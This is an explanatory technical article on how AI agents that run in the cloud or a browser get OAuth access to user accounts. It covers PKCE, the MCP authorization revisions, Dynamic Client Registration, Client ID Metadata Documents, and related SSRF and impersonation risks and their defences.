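# Client identity and user consent for AI agents that run in the cloud or in a browser

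## How an AI assistant gets access to an account, and what changes when it runs on a server

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks for a person by operating other software. To read the person's mail, book a flight or file an invoice, it needs access to the person's accounts with other companies. Each company has to determine which program is requesting access (client identity) and what the account's owner has agreed to let it do (user consent). The usual method on the web is OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account at another service without sharing the password. OAuth 2.0 was published in October 2012, and its rules developed around applications whose developers had registered them with the service in advance, and around programs on the user's own machine. Many AI assistants now run on a vendor's servers or inside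 a browser, and they connect to services with which the vendor has had no dealings.

Ana uses a hosted assistant at assistant.example and wants it to read her invoices, which she keeps with a service at invoices.example. Without OAuth, she would have to give the assistant her password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft that is to replace OAuth 2.0, lists the problems this causes. The assistant has to store the password, typically in readable form. It can do everything Ana can do, with no time limit. She can end the assistant's access only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other program that uses it. A break-in at the assistant's vendor exposes the password and every account where she reused it.

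### The authorization code flow

OAuth replaces the password with a token, a string that stands for a limited permission and that the service issues to one application. Hardt and colleagues define four roles. Ana is the resource owner. The assistant is the client, which in OAuth means the application asking for access, wherever it runs. The resource server holds the invoices. The authorization server logs Ana in, asks for her consent and issues the tokens. One company may run both servers, as invoices.example does.

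The client first needs an entry at the authorization server. The entry holds a public client identifier (`client_id`), the type of client, and one or more redirect URIs, the addresses to which the server may send Ana's browser after she decides whether to grant access. The identifier alone is not proof of the client's identity. Assume for now that the assistant's vendor filled in a form on the developer pages of invoices.example last year and received the identifier `assistant-4821`.

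Ana clicks "Connect". The assistant generates a fresh random string, the code verifier, keeps it to itself, and redirects her browser to the authorization server with a request like this (broken into lines for reading):

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=assistant-4821
    &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fcallback
    &scope=invoices.read
    &state=k7Qz
    &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
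    &code_challenge_method=S256
Host: invoices.example
```

The scope is the permission the assistant wants. OAuth defines no scopes of its own, so each service defines its own, and the authorization server may grant less than the client asked for as long as it reports what it granted. The assistant uses the `state` value for its own bookkeeping, and the server returns it unchanged. The authorization server looks up `assistant-4821` and compares the redirect URI with the registered one character by character, refusing the request if they differ by even a slash. The match must be exact because the server will send a one-time code to that address, and an attacker who could change the address would receive the code.

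Next, the authorization server logs Ana in and shows her a consent page with assistant.example's request to see her invoices. These steps happen between her browser and invoices.example, so the assistant never handles her password and doesn't need to be changed if the service adds a second login factor.

When Ana approves, the authorization server redirects her browser to the callback address with an authorization code in the URL. The code doesn't yet give access to her account. Hardt and colleagues recommend that it expire within ten minutes, and the server must accept it only once. If a second valid attempt uses the same code, the server must refuse it and should revoke any tokens it already issued for that code, because either attempt may have come from a thief.

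The assistant's server now contacts the authorization server directly to exchange the code for an access token. It sends the code, the code verifier and, if it has any, proof of its own identity. The reply contains the access token, its lifetime (3,600 seconds in the example from Hardt and colleagues) and perhaps a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens. Using a code first keeps the access token out of the browser, where Ana or someone else might see it, and lets the authorization server authenticate the client.

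The assistant requests the invoices from the resource server and attaches the access token to each request. This is usually a bearer token, meaning that anyone who holds the string can use it. The assistant sends the refresh token only to the authorization server. It does this when the access token expires, to get a new one without Ana noticing.

### What PKCE proves, and what takes a key

The code verifier belongs to a technique with the name Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). The verifier is 43 to 128 characters long, and the client makes a new one for every request. What travels through the browser at the start is only a hash of it:

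$$\text{code\_challenge} = \text{BASE64URL}(\text{SHA256}(\text{code\_verifier}))$$

The authorization server stores the challenge with the code it issues. When a program presents the code, the server hashes the verifier sent with it and compares the result with the stored challenge. A program that has intercepted the code can't produce the verifier, even if it also has the challenge, because SHA-256 is infeasible to reverse. PKCE also stops an attacker from using Ana's stolen code in his own session with the real assistant. The assistant would send the verifier from the attacker's session, which doesn't match the challenge stored with Ana's code.

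PKCE lets the authorization server conclude that the client redeeming an authorization code is the same one that requested it. It does not establish who that client is, so an impostor that starts the flow itself can supply a valid verifier.

A client needs a credential to prove its identity. OAuth calls clients confidential if they have credentials with the authorization server and public if they don't. In practice, which kind a client is depends on where it runs. A vendor can keep a secret on its own server, but not in a program it distributes, because any user can open a copy and read it. For client credentials, Hardt and colleagues recommend key pairs over shared passwords, because the client signs with a private key and the authorization server stores no secret that a thief could use. They also advise considering how certain a client's identity is before allowing it to do riskier things,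 such as skipping the consent page on later visits.

### MCP, and why the first version had no login

OAuth gives the assistant access to the account, but it doesn't specify how the assistant finds out what a service can do or how it calls the service's functions. Most of the rules discussed here come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic released in late 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that lists unpaid invoices, and an MCP client inside the AI application calls them. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main development kits.

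Despite its name, an MCP server can run on the same computer as its client. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification describes two standard transports. With stdio, the client launches the MCP server as a local subprocess, and the two exchange lines of text over standard input and output. With Streamable HTTP, the MCP server can run anywhere on the web, and the client sends it ordinary web requests.

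Stdio came with no login, which made sense for a local program. As the history *MCP Authentication*, last updated in March 2026, explains, the subprocess runs in the user's own security context, with the same files, environment variables and permissions as the program that started it. Ana has already logged in to her laptop, and a login between two programs that both run with her rights would protect nothing, since either could read her files anyway. This reasoning covers only the link between the assistant and the subprocess. If the subprocess fetches invoices over the network, invoices.example still requires a credential. The subprocess reads one from its environment, typically a key that Ana created on the service's website and pasted into a settings file. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), stdio servers should still take credentials from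 the environment, and the OAuth rules apply only to HTTP.

None of that carries over to a remote server, which shares no files or environment with the assistant. The project added rules for the remote case in stages. The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), left authentication and authorization out of the core and let clients and servers agree on their own methods. In March 2025, the revised Model Context Protocol (2025) adopted OAuth 2.1, made PKCE compulsory for all clients and recommended Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), which lets an unknown client register itself automatically. In June, the maintainers classed MCP servers as resource servers that point clients to an authorization server and, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog, required clients to name the server they want a token for, so that a malicious server couldn't collect tokens that work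 on other servers. In the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the maintainers shifted the recommendation from DCR to Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD), files whose web address serves as the client's identifier. They also told clients to refuse any authorization server that doesn't advertise PKCE, and set out how a client requests further permissions midway. With the revision of 28 July 2026, listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), they formally deprecated DCR, tied each client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them, and required clients to check which server an authorization response comes from whenever the response names one. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that none of the July changes are new to OAuth and that the revision mostly spells out how existing practices apply. Authorization is still optional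 in MCP.

Under the current rules, Ana's hosted assistant goes through a few steps before the OAuth flow. She pastes in the address of the MCP server at invoices.example. The assistant sends the server a request without a token and gets back the status code 401 (unauthorized) and a pointer to a metadata file. That file identifies the authorization server, which publishes its own metadata file with the login and token addresses. The assistant obtains a client identifier, and the flow then runs as it would for any web application, with two additions. The request includes a `resource` parameter that identifies the MCP server, and an MCP server must reject tokens issued for any other server. The assistant also records the authorization server's identifier before sending Ana's browser there, and compares it with the `iss` field in the response.

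The second addition is a defence against mix-up attacks. An assistant may deal with hundreds of authorization servers, and a dishonest one can try to trick it into handing over a code that an honest one issued. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers wrote, when announcing the release candidate, that these attacks are more prevalent where one client talks to many servers. The defence depends on the `iss` field, but MCP only recommends that authorization servers send it, and if a server neither sends nor advertises it, the client proceeds anyway. The OAuth 2.1 draft already makes the field mandatory, and according to the MCP specification, a later revision is expected to do the same.

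### Four places an assistant can run

The usefulness of these checks depends on where the client runs. The table compares four settings for the same job, reading Ana's invoices.

| | Local subprocess | Desktop program with a localhost redirect | Web-hosted client | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the credentials sit | In a settings file or environment variable on Ana's machine | In the program's storage on Ana's machine | On the vendor's servers, next to those of other users | In the browser, as the cookie of Ana's logged-in session |
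| Whether the client can keep a key | Not from Ana, nor from other programs with her rights | No secret that ships with the program; a key issued at runtime is possible | Yes | It has no OAuth key in this setting, only the session |
| Who can receive the redirect | Nobody; there is no redirect | Whichever program is listening on the port | Whoever controls the web domain | Nobody; there is no redirect |
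| What reaches the service | The key Ana pasted in | A token, issued to a `client_id` that other programs can copy | A token, issued to a client with a domain and perhaps a signature | What looks like Ana using the website |

The local subprocess is the simplest option and gives the service the least information. A key that Ana made by hand identifies her account, but it doesn't show whether the assistant or a script she wrote used it.

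A desktop program also goes through OAuth, but it has no web address at which to receive the redirect. The standard solution is the loopback interface, an address such as 127.0.0.1 that always refers to the computer itself. The program opens a port, say 51004, and listens. The authorization server redirects Ana's browser to that port, and the browser passes the code to the program without it leaving her computer. Because the operating system assigns free ports more or less at random, authorization servers must accept any port number here, the one exception to exact matching. Hardt and colleagues warn that on some systems other programs can intercept what arrives on the loopback interface, and they advise opening the port only for the duration of the flow. PKCE makes an intercepted code useless, but as a public client the program still can't prove which program it is. When desktop clients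 registered themselves, authorization servers commonly treated them as web applications and rejected the localhost address. Since the July 2026 revision, MCP clients have had to declare which kind of application they are.

OAuth calls the web-hosted client a web application. Its tokens stay on the vendor's server, where neither Ana nor other programs on her laptop can reach them. The redirect goes to an HTTPS address at assistant.example, so an attacker would need control of the domain or the vendor's machines to intercept it, which is much harder than listening on a port. The service can hold one client entry for the vendor and a separate grant for each user. A failure is larger, though, because one break-in at the vendor may expose the tokens of every user who has connected anything.

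Browser agents, which operate web pages much as a person does, can work without OAuth. (They are different from what the OAuth documents call browser-based applications, which are web pages whose own code acts as the client.) If Ana is logged in to invoices.example and the agent clicks through the site in her session, the service receives her cookie but no `client_id`. The OAuth documents have long treated a similar arrangement as a hazard. Hardt and colleagues forbid desktop and mobile programs to show the login page in a browser window of their own, because the program could then record keystrokes, submit the consent form by itself, and copy session cookies to act as the user. An agent with full control of Ana's browser has much the same powers, but she has granted them deliberately.

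### Assumptions that fail

Several assumptions behind the older arrangements don't hold for a hosted assistant. In ordinary OAuth, an application's developer decides which services it works with. MCP users commonly paste a server's address into their assistant, so the user selects the resource server instead of the developer, as the maintainers explain in a Model Context Protocol blog post on client registration. If a vendor lets the assistant look for tools by itself, the model may even make the choice. Nobody at the vendor has then judged whether the service is honest or read up on its scopes. According to the November 2025 specification, general-purpose clients typically lack the knowledge to choose scopes sensibly, so they request every scope on the server's published list if the server gives no guidance.

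The client and the service therefore usually have no prior relationship. The vendor of assistant.example has probably never registered it with invoices.example. *MCP Authentication* calls this the "mutual stranger problem". If every assistant had to register with every service, fifty assistants and a thousand services would need 50,000 registrations, and the numbers of assistants and services keep growing. Some client developers have registered with a few authorization servers, but the maintainers consider that a partial fix that can't scale.

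The assumption that the user is present fails less completely. Tabata observes that OAuth deployments often assume short interactions, while agents may work long after the user has left and may discover that they need more privileges. He also notes that background access is not new in enterprise systems. A refresh token lets Ana's assistant read invoices at three in the morning while she is asleep. But it can only be used to get access tokens with the same scope or a narrower one. If Ana agreed only to reading and the assistant finds that it also has to send an invoice, it can't get that permission until she returns to the consent page.

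On a laptop, it was also safe to assume that one running program served one user. The operating system kept Ana's programs apart from other people's, and a code that arrived on her machine was for her. A hosted assistant runs thousands of these flows at once and has to match each incoming code to the right person, or Ana's invoices end up in a stranger's chat. Hardt and colleagues therefore require a client that deals with several authorization servers to accept a response only from the browser in which the request began. Under the MCP rules, the client keeps the expected issuer in the same per-request record as the PKCE verifier. Web applications have always had to match responses to users, so the assumption that fails here comes from local assistants more than from OAuth.

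One advantage of hosting, according to the maintainers' post, is that trust is more straightforward for web-based clients because they have an HTTPS domain tied to a certificate authority, whereas a desktop program can't hold a secret and has trouble showing that it is genuine and unmodified. The vendor of assistant.example can publish a file at its own address, receive redirects there and sign requests with a private key that never leaves its servers. A service with no prior knowledge of the assistant can use all three to check that it is dealing with whoever controls that domain.

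## Registering a client the service has never met

Before invoices.example can ask Ana for consent, it needs at least the assistant's name, to show on the consent page, and the redirect URIs to which it may send a code. The example so far assumed that the vendor had typed both into a form last year. Suppose instead that Ana is the first person to connect this assistant to this service. The authorization server can get the information in three ways. With pre-registration, a person enters it in advance. With Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), the client posts it to the server shortly before the first login. With a Client ID Metadata Document (CIMD), the client publishes it at its own web address, and the server fetches it.

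Pre-registration gives the service the most information, because the developer opens an account and the service then has a record of who is responsible for the client. *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* (Parecki, 2026) names Google and Salesforce as companies that can insist on this because their ecosystems are closed. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025), the proposal that brought CIMD into MCP, still calls pre-registration the best solution where the two sides already have a relationship. It doesn't work where they have none, partly because the service may not exist yet when the vendor ships the client. Ana could register the assistant herself by creating an OAuth client on the developer pages of invoices.example and copying its identifier and secret into the assistant's settings.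 MCP recommends that clients offer this option, but it's a lot to ask of someone who wants to see her invoices.

### Dynamic Client Registration

DCR, an OAuth standard since 2015, replaces the form with an automatic request. The assistant finds the registration address in the authorization server's metadata and sends this:

```
POST /register HTTP/1.1
Host: invoices.example
Content-Type: application/json

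{
  "client_name": "Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"],
  "application_type": "web",
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "client_secret_basic"
}
```

The server creates an entry and replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 201 Created
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "client_id": "c-90417",
  "client_secret": "vN3x-example-only",
  "client_secret_expires_at": 0,
  "client_name": "Assistant",
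  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"],
  "application_type": "web",
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "client_secret_basic"
}
```

The login then runs as before, with `c-90417` in place of `assistant-4821`, and Ana notices nothing. The registration request carries no credential, so anyone can register a client under any name, which makes impersonation easy.

MCP's designers adopted DCR because it solved their most urgent problem, which was connecting clients and services that had no prior relationship. The engineer Kenton Varda, quoted in Willison (2025), says that practically nobody had implemented DCR before MCP required it, and that it may be the most important thing the specification made possible. DCR was also more mature than the alternative, CIMD. It was already a finished standard when MCP adopted OAuth in March 2025, while the OAuth working group of the Internet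 Engineering Task Force (IETF) didn't adopt CIMD until that October.

DCR spread quickly from there. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 2,428 live remote servers that use OAuth, of which 1,118 (46%) advertised a registration endpoint. At least 50 of those endpoints returned a "not found" error when tested, so the share that works is somewhat lower. Alpic, a vendor of tools for MCP apps, reports that two large login providers, Google and GitHub, don't support DCR, so developers had to put another provider in front of them.

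After replying to a registration request, the server holds a record for a client that may never return. Each installation of a desktop program usually registers separately. The Model Context Protocol maintainers explain that someone who uses Claude Desktop first on Windows and then on a Mac creates two registrations, and that an administrator may face thousands of records for one application with no obvious pattern. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)*, an issue in its public tracker, gives this accumulation as a reason to add CIMD.

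Parecki describes problems with the obvious rules for deleting old client records. If the server deletes every record that goes unused for some hours, it breaks clients that register well before their first use or that people use rarely. If it waits until a client's last refresh token expires, it has to keep that client's record until then, and on a busy server the table still grows.

A client also has no way to detect that its entry has been deleted. Suppose invoices.example deletes `c-90417` and the assistant sends Ana there again. The server no longer has a trusted redirect URI for this identifier, and if it redirected her to the address in the request, attackers could use the server to send people anywhere. So it shows Ana an error page and sends nothing back to the assistant. Parecki observes that clients tend to register again at every login to avoid this, which fills the table faster.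 The registration endpoint also lets anyone on the internet write to the server's database, so the operator has to add rate limits to keep it from filling up.

A hosted assistant should cause less of this growth because one entry serves all its users, as long as the vendor trusts the authorization server to keep that entry. The assistant still has to store an identifier and a secret for every authorization server its users have ever connected to.

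### A metadata file for assistant.example

The idea behind CIMD, using a web address to identify a client, is older than MCP. Parecki (2025) notes in *Client ID Metadata Document Adopted by the OAuth Working Group* that IndieAuth, a login protocol built around personal websites, has identified clients by URL for over a decade. The social network Bluesky also used CIMD before MCP did. The current version of *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) is draft 03, dated 2 November 2026, and may still change.

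The vendor of assistant.example publishes this file at `https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json`:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Assistant",
  "client_uri": "https://assistant.example",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code", "refresh_token"],
  "response_types": ["code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_methods_supported": ["private_key_jwt"],
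  "jwks_uri": "https://assistant.example/oauth/jwks.json"
}
```

When Ana clicks "Connect", the assistant first checks the authorization server's metadata for `client_id_metadata_document_supported: true`, because otherwise it might send her to a server that can't interpret the identifier. It then redirects her browser as before, but with the file's address as the `client_id`.

The authorization server first checks the form of the client's address. The address must use `https` and have a path other than `/`, since the file would otherwise have to replace the site's home page. It can't contain a username, a fragment (the part after `#`) or the path segments `.` and `..`, and it should have no query string. The server compares addresses character by character and must not normalize them first, so `https://assistant.example:443/oauth/client.json` identifies a different client from the same address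 without `:443`, even though 443 is the default port. Parecki and Smith also advise rejecting an address that equals the server's own identifier or that of a server it trusts, because the client's address appears in tokens, where a reader could otherwise mistake the client for the server.

Carleton and Parecki recommend fetching the file only after Ana has logged in, so that people without an account can't make the server send requests. Before connecting, the server looks up the IP address of assistant.example and must refuse to connect if the address is in a special-use range, such as those for private networks or the machine itself. The same rule applies to any URL listed in the file that the server goes on to fetch, including `jwks_uri`, where the client publishes its public keys.

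The server then requests the file and accepts only a 200 status code. It must not follow redirects automatically, so link shorteners can't serve as client identifiers. Because the client controls how much data it sends, the server should stop reading at a fixed limit and treat anything longer as an error. Parecki and Smith recommend a limit of 5 kilobytes, roughly ten times the size of the file above.

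The `client_id` inside the file must match the address the server fetched it from, again character by character. If an attacker copies the assistant's file to `https://attacker.example/client.json`, the copy still contains the old address, so the server rejects it. The attacker can change the `client_id` to match, but the file then describes a client at attacker.example. The check also keeps a server from treating an unrelated JSON file as a client.

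Next, the server checks that the redirect URI in Ana's request exactly matches one in the file's list, apart from the port number of a loopback address. A server may also require the redirect URI to be on the same origin as the file, and assistant.example would pass this test too. The server then compares the file's grant types and response types with those it supports, and refuses the client if they have none in common.

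Anyone can read the file, so it can't contain a shared secret. The assistant instead declares `private_key_jwt` as its authentication method. When its server redeems the code, it signs a short statement with its private key, and invoices.example verifies the signature with the public key from `jwks_uri`. If the authorization server supports this method, it must require the signature. This makes the hosted assistant a confidential client at a service that had no previous record of it.

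If all of this succeeds, Ana sees the consent page. If a check fails, the server must not redirect her to the client and should show her the error itself. The server may cache the file and should respect the caching instructions that came with it, within its own upper and lower limits. Carleton and Parecki suggested a maximum of 24 hours. The server must not cache errors or malformed files.

### Draft 03 and the version that MCP cites

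Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration*, part of the July 2026 specification, requires anyone who implements CIMD to follow draft 00 of Parecki and Smith's *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (October 2025). That draft is three revisions out of date, and some of the changes since then affect whether a client and a server can connect.

The most troublesome difference between MCP's sample file and draft 03 is in how a client declares its authentication methods. The sample file sets the singular property `token_endpoint_auth_method` to `none`. In draft 03, Parecki and Smith advise against that property because it ties the client to one method everywhere, and prefer the list `token_endpoint_auth_methods_supported`. With the list `["none", "private_key_jwt"]`, a client can sign at servers that support signatures and act as a public client at the others. Servers may still read the singular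 property when the list is missing, but they don't have to. An older server that looks only for the singular property will not find it in the file for assistant.example, and might fall back on OAuth's general default, a shared secret, which CIMD forbids. The vendor can avoid both problems by publishing both properties, which draft 03 permits if the list includes the single value.

Draft 03 now specifies that a client whose file contains neither property is public, and that a server must reject it if it tries to authenticate. A client that declares `private_key_jwt` must publish its keys. The address can no longer end at the root of the domain, whereas MCP's text requires only "a path component". The exception for loopback ports is also new in draft 03, so a desktop program that uses a random port may fail at a server built to draft 00. Draft 01 introduced the requirement for status code 200.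 The security considerations that MCP cites as section 6 are now in section 10.

Parecki and Smith's draft 03 also differs from MCP by requiring the `iss` field in the authorization response. The field defends against mix-up attacks, and MCP leaves it optional for servers. Carleton and Parecki wrote in 2025 that the plan was for MCP to keep up with later drafts. Until it does, a server can apply draft 03's stricter rules and continue to read the old authentication property for clients that still use it.

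### The order of preference in MCP

An MCP client that supports all three methods should first use any pre-registered details it has for the authorization server. If it has none, it should use CIMD if the server advertises support for it, or otherwise DCR if the server advertises a registration endpoint. If neither is available, it asks the user to enter the details. The assistant has no pre-registered details for invoices.example, so it uses its metadata file. It needs DCR only for servers that don't support CIMD.

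A client that uses DCR must state its application type. "Native" covers desktop and mobile apps, command-line tools, and web applications that run on the user's own machine at a `localhost` address. "Web" covers applications on a remote host, including assistant.example. If a client omits the field, servers that follow OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, assume "web". The type lets a server check redirect URIs more precisely. DeCock's *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate* gives sample code for IdentityServer, the authorization server that his company sells. The code rejects a web client whose redirect URI doesn't use `https`, and lets a native client use plain `http` only for a loopback address. Clients must be prepared for refusals and should show the user an understandable error. They may also try again with a different type, which suggests that the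 declared type is weak evidence of what the client is.

The vendor must store any identifier and secret it gets through DCR or pre-registration under the `issuer` identifier of the server that issued them. Suppose invoices.example switches login providers, and its MCP metadata now points to the new one. The assistant must not present the old credentials there. With DCR it registers again, and with pre-registered details it should report an error. DeCock compares the rule to not reusing passwords. The danger is similar, because a dishonest MCP server could change its metadata to point to a login server it controls and collect the secret. CIMD identifiers are exempt because they work at every authorization server and the file contains no secret, so the assistant can keep using the same identifier after the move.

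### Fetching an address that a stranger supplies

CIMD requires an authorization server to fetch a URL chosen by an unknown party. This exposes the server to server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker uses a server to reach systems they can't access directly. The invoices.example authorization server, for example, probably sits on a network with internal administration pages. If an attacker starts a login and gives the URL of one of those pages as the `client_id`, a server that doesn't check the URL will request the page from inside the firewall.

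NVD's *CVE-2026-32236 Detail* describes a flaw of this kind in Backstage, an open framework for developer portals. Before version 0.27.1, its experimental CIMD feature checked the first hostname against the private address ranges, then followed redirects without checking again. An attacker could therefore supply a public address that redirected to an internal one. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32236* (2026), the impact was limited because the attacker couldn't read the response or control the request's method and headers, and an operator had to switch the feature on.

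The address check is easy to get wrong. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation reported that the CIMD code in `ash_authentication_oauth2_server`, a package for running an authorization server, treated several kinds of non-public IPv6 address as public, including `::127.0.0.1`, which contains the loopback address. An attacker who controlled the domain's DNS records could return such an address and make the server connect to itself. A careful implementation checks every address the lookup returns and then connects to the address it checked, because the attacker's DNS server may return a different address on a second lookup.

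DCR can cause the same problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1180* (2026) describes a flaw in the authorization server Keycloak, which fetched the `jwks_uri` from a registration request without checking where it led. The problem is more extensive with CIMD because the first contact with any unknown client begins with a fetch, while a DCR server fetches something only if the registration contains a URL it needs.

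Attackers might also try to overload a third party's website by making many authorization servers fetch from it. Carleton and Parecki consider this unattractive to attackers, because each request uses about as much of the attacker's bandwidth as the target's, and the servers can cache what they fetch.

### Lapsed domains and edited files

CIMD makes the client's identity depend on an address, which the vendor can lose. If the company behind assistant.example closes and lets the domain expire, whoever buys it can publish a new file at the old address, with new keys, and invoices.example will treat the buyer's client as the original. Parecki and Smith tell operators to plan on controlling the address indefinitely, and they offer no technical remedy.

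A lapsed domain also harms clients that registered by other means, because the domain's new owner receives any codes sent to the old redirect URI. But if the server requires clients to authenticate, the new owner can't redeem those codes without the client's secret, which the original vendor stored elsewhere. With CIMD, the domain determines both the redirect URI and the keys, so the new owner controls both. The new owner still doesn't get the refresh tokens, which were on the original vendor's machines.

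If a vendor chooses to move to a new address, the authorization server treats that address as a new client, and Ana may have to give her consent again.

The file can also change while its address stays the same. A vendor can therefore replace a signing key by publishing the new one and waiting for servers to fetch the updated file. But a client that Ana approved may also have a different name, redirect URIs and keys a month later. Parecki and Smith leave the response to the authorization server, which may revoke tokens, ask Ana again or do nothing. They note that regular key changes are good practice, so a server that revoked all of a client's tokens at each new key would penalize careful vendors. An additional redirect URI on another domain is more suspicious, because codes could then go to a party that wasn't involved when Ana consented. To detect these changes, the server has to keep a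 record of the earlier file and compare it with the new one.

Caching delays both good and bad changes. If a thief steals the assistant's signing key and the vendor replaces it at nine in the morning, a server that caches keys for 24 hours may accept the stolen one until nine the next day. With a very short cache, the server sends more requests and depends more on the vendor's website being up. Draft 03 reduces that dependence. A timeout shouldn't invalidate existing refresh tokens or make the server discard a valid cached copy. But if the server gets a file and its `client_id` no longer matches, the server should invalidate the client's refresh tokens at once.

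Parecki and Smith also require clients to serve the same file to everyone who requests it. Otherwise, a vendor could show one name to a reviewer and another to users.

### Adoption, and the case for keeping DCR

Zuplo's *MCP compatibility matrix* (2026) is the most recent count of clients. The page dates from November, and the company last verified its client entries on 31 July. The matrix covers 22 clients and development kits, and marks a feature as unknown if no primary source shows whether a client or kit supports it.

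| Registration method | Yes | Partly | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registered client ID | 14 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| DCR | 15 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| CIMD | 7 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

CIMD is stronger than it looks from the raw numbers, because four of the five clients without it don't run the OAuth login at all and expect a developer to supply a token. Google's Gemini CLI is the only client that runs the login and is known not to support CIMD. The seven that support it include the hosted connectors of both Claude and ChatGPT, the closest real counterparts to Ana's assistant. There is still a real gap, since support is unknown for eight clients, including Cursor and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

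Several authorization server vendors have announced support for CIMD, but there is no comparable count of how many support it. Zuplo's table of identity providers has no column for CIMD because the company hasn't verified support provider by provider. WorkOS's *Client ID Metadata Support for MCP Auth* (2025) announced support in November 2025 and promised to keep DCR for clients that don't yet use CIMD. Authlete (2026) followed in February and Clerk (2026) in August. Clerk includes a setting for whether unknown clients may connect. Auth0 lets an administrator register a metadata address by hand and stores the contents in its database, which comes close to pre-registration. The OpenID Foundation has included CIMD in a planned interoperability test for MCP products. The vendors supply the login for many other services, so one announcement can cover many MCP servers, but each service may still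 have to turn the feature on.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers can remove DCR in the first revision on or after 28 July 2027 at the earliest, and they may wait longer. New implementations shouldn't adopt it.

Registration is still useful for clients without a stable address. Parecki and Smith acknowledge that CIMD serves such clients less well, such as a program still under development on someone's own machine. A hobbyist's command-line agent may have no website, or only a short-lived one. A company's internal tool may have an address only on the company network, which an authorization server elsewhere can't reach and, because the address is private, must not try to fetch from. For developers, Parecki and Smith suggest that the authorization server host metadata files itself, but they acknowledge that this is effectively still registration.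 Separate registration also lets the server give each installation of a desktop program its own secret and block one without affecting the rest. A shared metadata file doesn't allow this, because all copies have the same identifier and none can safely hold the private key.

The risk comes from how servers run DCR. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that support it and found registration flaws in 96.6% of them. One of those flaws is accepting any redirect URI from an anonymous sender. Open registration means nearly the same thing, so the figure reflects the design as much as careless programming. An operator that keeps DCR only for clients without an address can remove much of the danger by accepting only loopback redirect URIs at the registration endpoint, which prevents an attacker from registering a callback on a remote server. Hosted assistants would then have to use CIMD or pre-registration,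 and any that still depend on DCR would lose access until their vendors publish a CIMD file.

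## Checking that the client is what it claims to be

The authorization server at invoices.example now has a metadata file with the client name "Assistant", but anyone could have written that name. An attacker can publish a valid file at `https://attacker.example/client.json` with the same name, a copy of the logo, and `https://assistant.example` as the `client_uri`, the link to the client's website. Parecki and Smith forbid servers to require that the file and the website share a domain, because companies often host them separately. The server has verified only the address the file came from.

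The consent page should show the hostname of the client identifier, and the server may withhold the name and logo until someone has reviewed the client. A server that shows a logo must download it, check that it is a valid image and serve its own copy. Otherwise, the client could swap in another company's logo after the review.

### What control of a domain proves

The fetch shows that whoever controls that address at assistant.example also chose the redirect URIs. If an attacker sends Ana a login link with the assistant's `client_id`, the server accepts only the redirect URIs in the assistant's file. The code therefore goes to assistant.example, which has no login in progress to match it with. To receive the code, the attacker has to use his own `client_id`, and then Ana sees his hostname.

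Control of a domain doesn't show that its operator is honest. Parecki gives the example of an attacker who registers acme-login.com to pose as acme.com and publishes a convincing file there. The attacker owns acme-login.com, so he can get a certificate for it, receive redirects and sign with his own key. To find out whether the domain belongs to Acme, the server needs outside information, such as a reputation service or a list of Acme's domains. Parecki claims only that CIMD gives the server a domain on which to base a decision. A server that accepts every domain is about as exposed to impersonation as it was with DCR.

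The domain also identifies only the vendor. Thousands of people may use assistant.example, and other companies may build their own agents on it, yet all their requests arrive with the same client identifier and signing key. The service can distinguish Ana from other users because each has a separate grant. But if Ana runs one agent for bookkeeping and another for travel, the service can't tell which one requested her invoices. It also can't tell which model the agent used, since the vendor can replace the model without changing the file or the key. The OAuth working group's minutes from November 2025 (IETF, 2025) record the need for a way to refer to a particular installation of an app, a concept the group hadn't yet named.

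The vendor could publish a separate metadata file for each customer, each at its own address. The service would still depend on the vendor to keep the customers apart, and many client identifiers on one domain might look suspicious. In *Client ID Metadata Document*, their slides for the same IETF meeting, Parecki and Smith (2025) suggest counting the client identifiers on a domain to detect spammy sites. Naming the agent in the token would be more direct.

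### What the hosted assistant signs

When the assistant redeems the code, the statement it signs under `private_key_jwt` is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a standard format for signed JSON data. Before encoding and signing, the JWT consists of a header and a body:

```
Header:
{
  "typ": "client-authentication+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "kid": "key-7"
}

Body:
{
  "iss": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
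  "sub": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) and subject (`sub`) are the same because the assistant is making a statement about itself. The audience (`aud`) is the authorization server that should accept the statement. The last two fields are the issue and expiry times, which are five minutes apart in this example.

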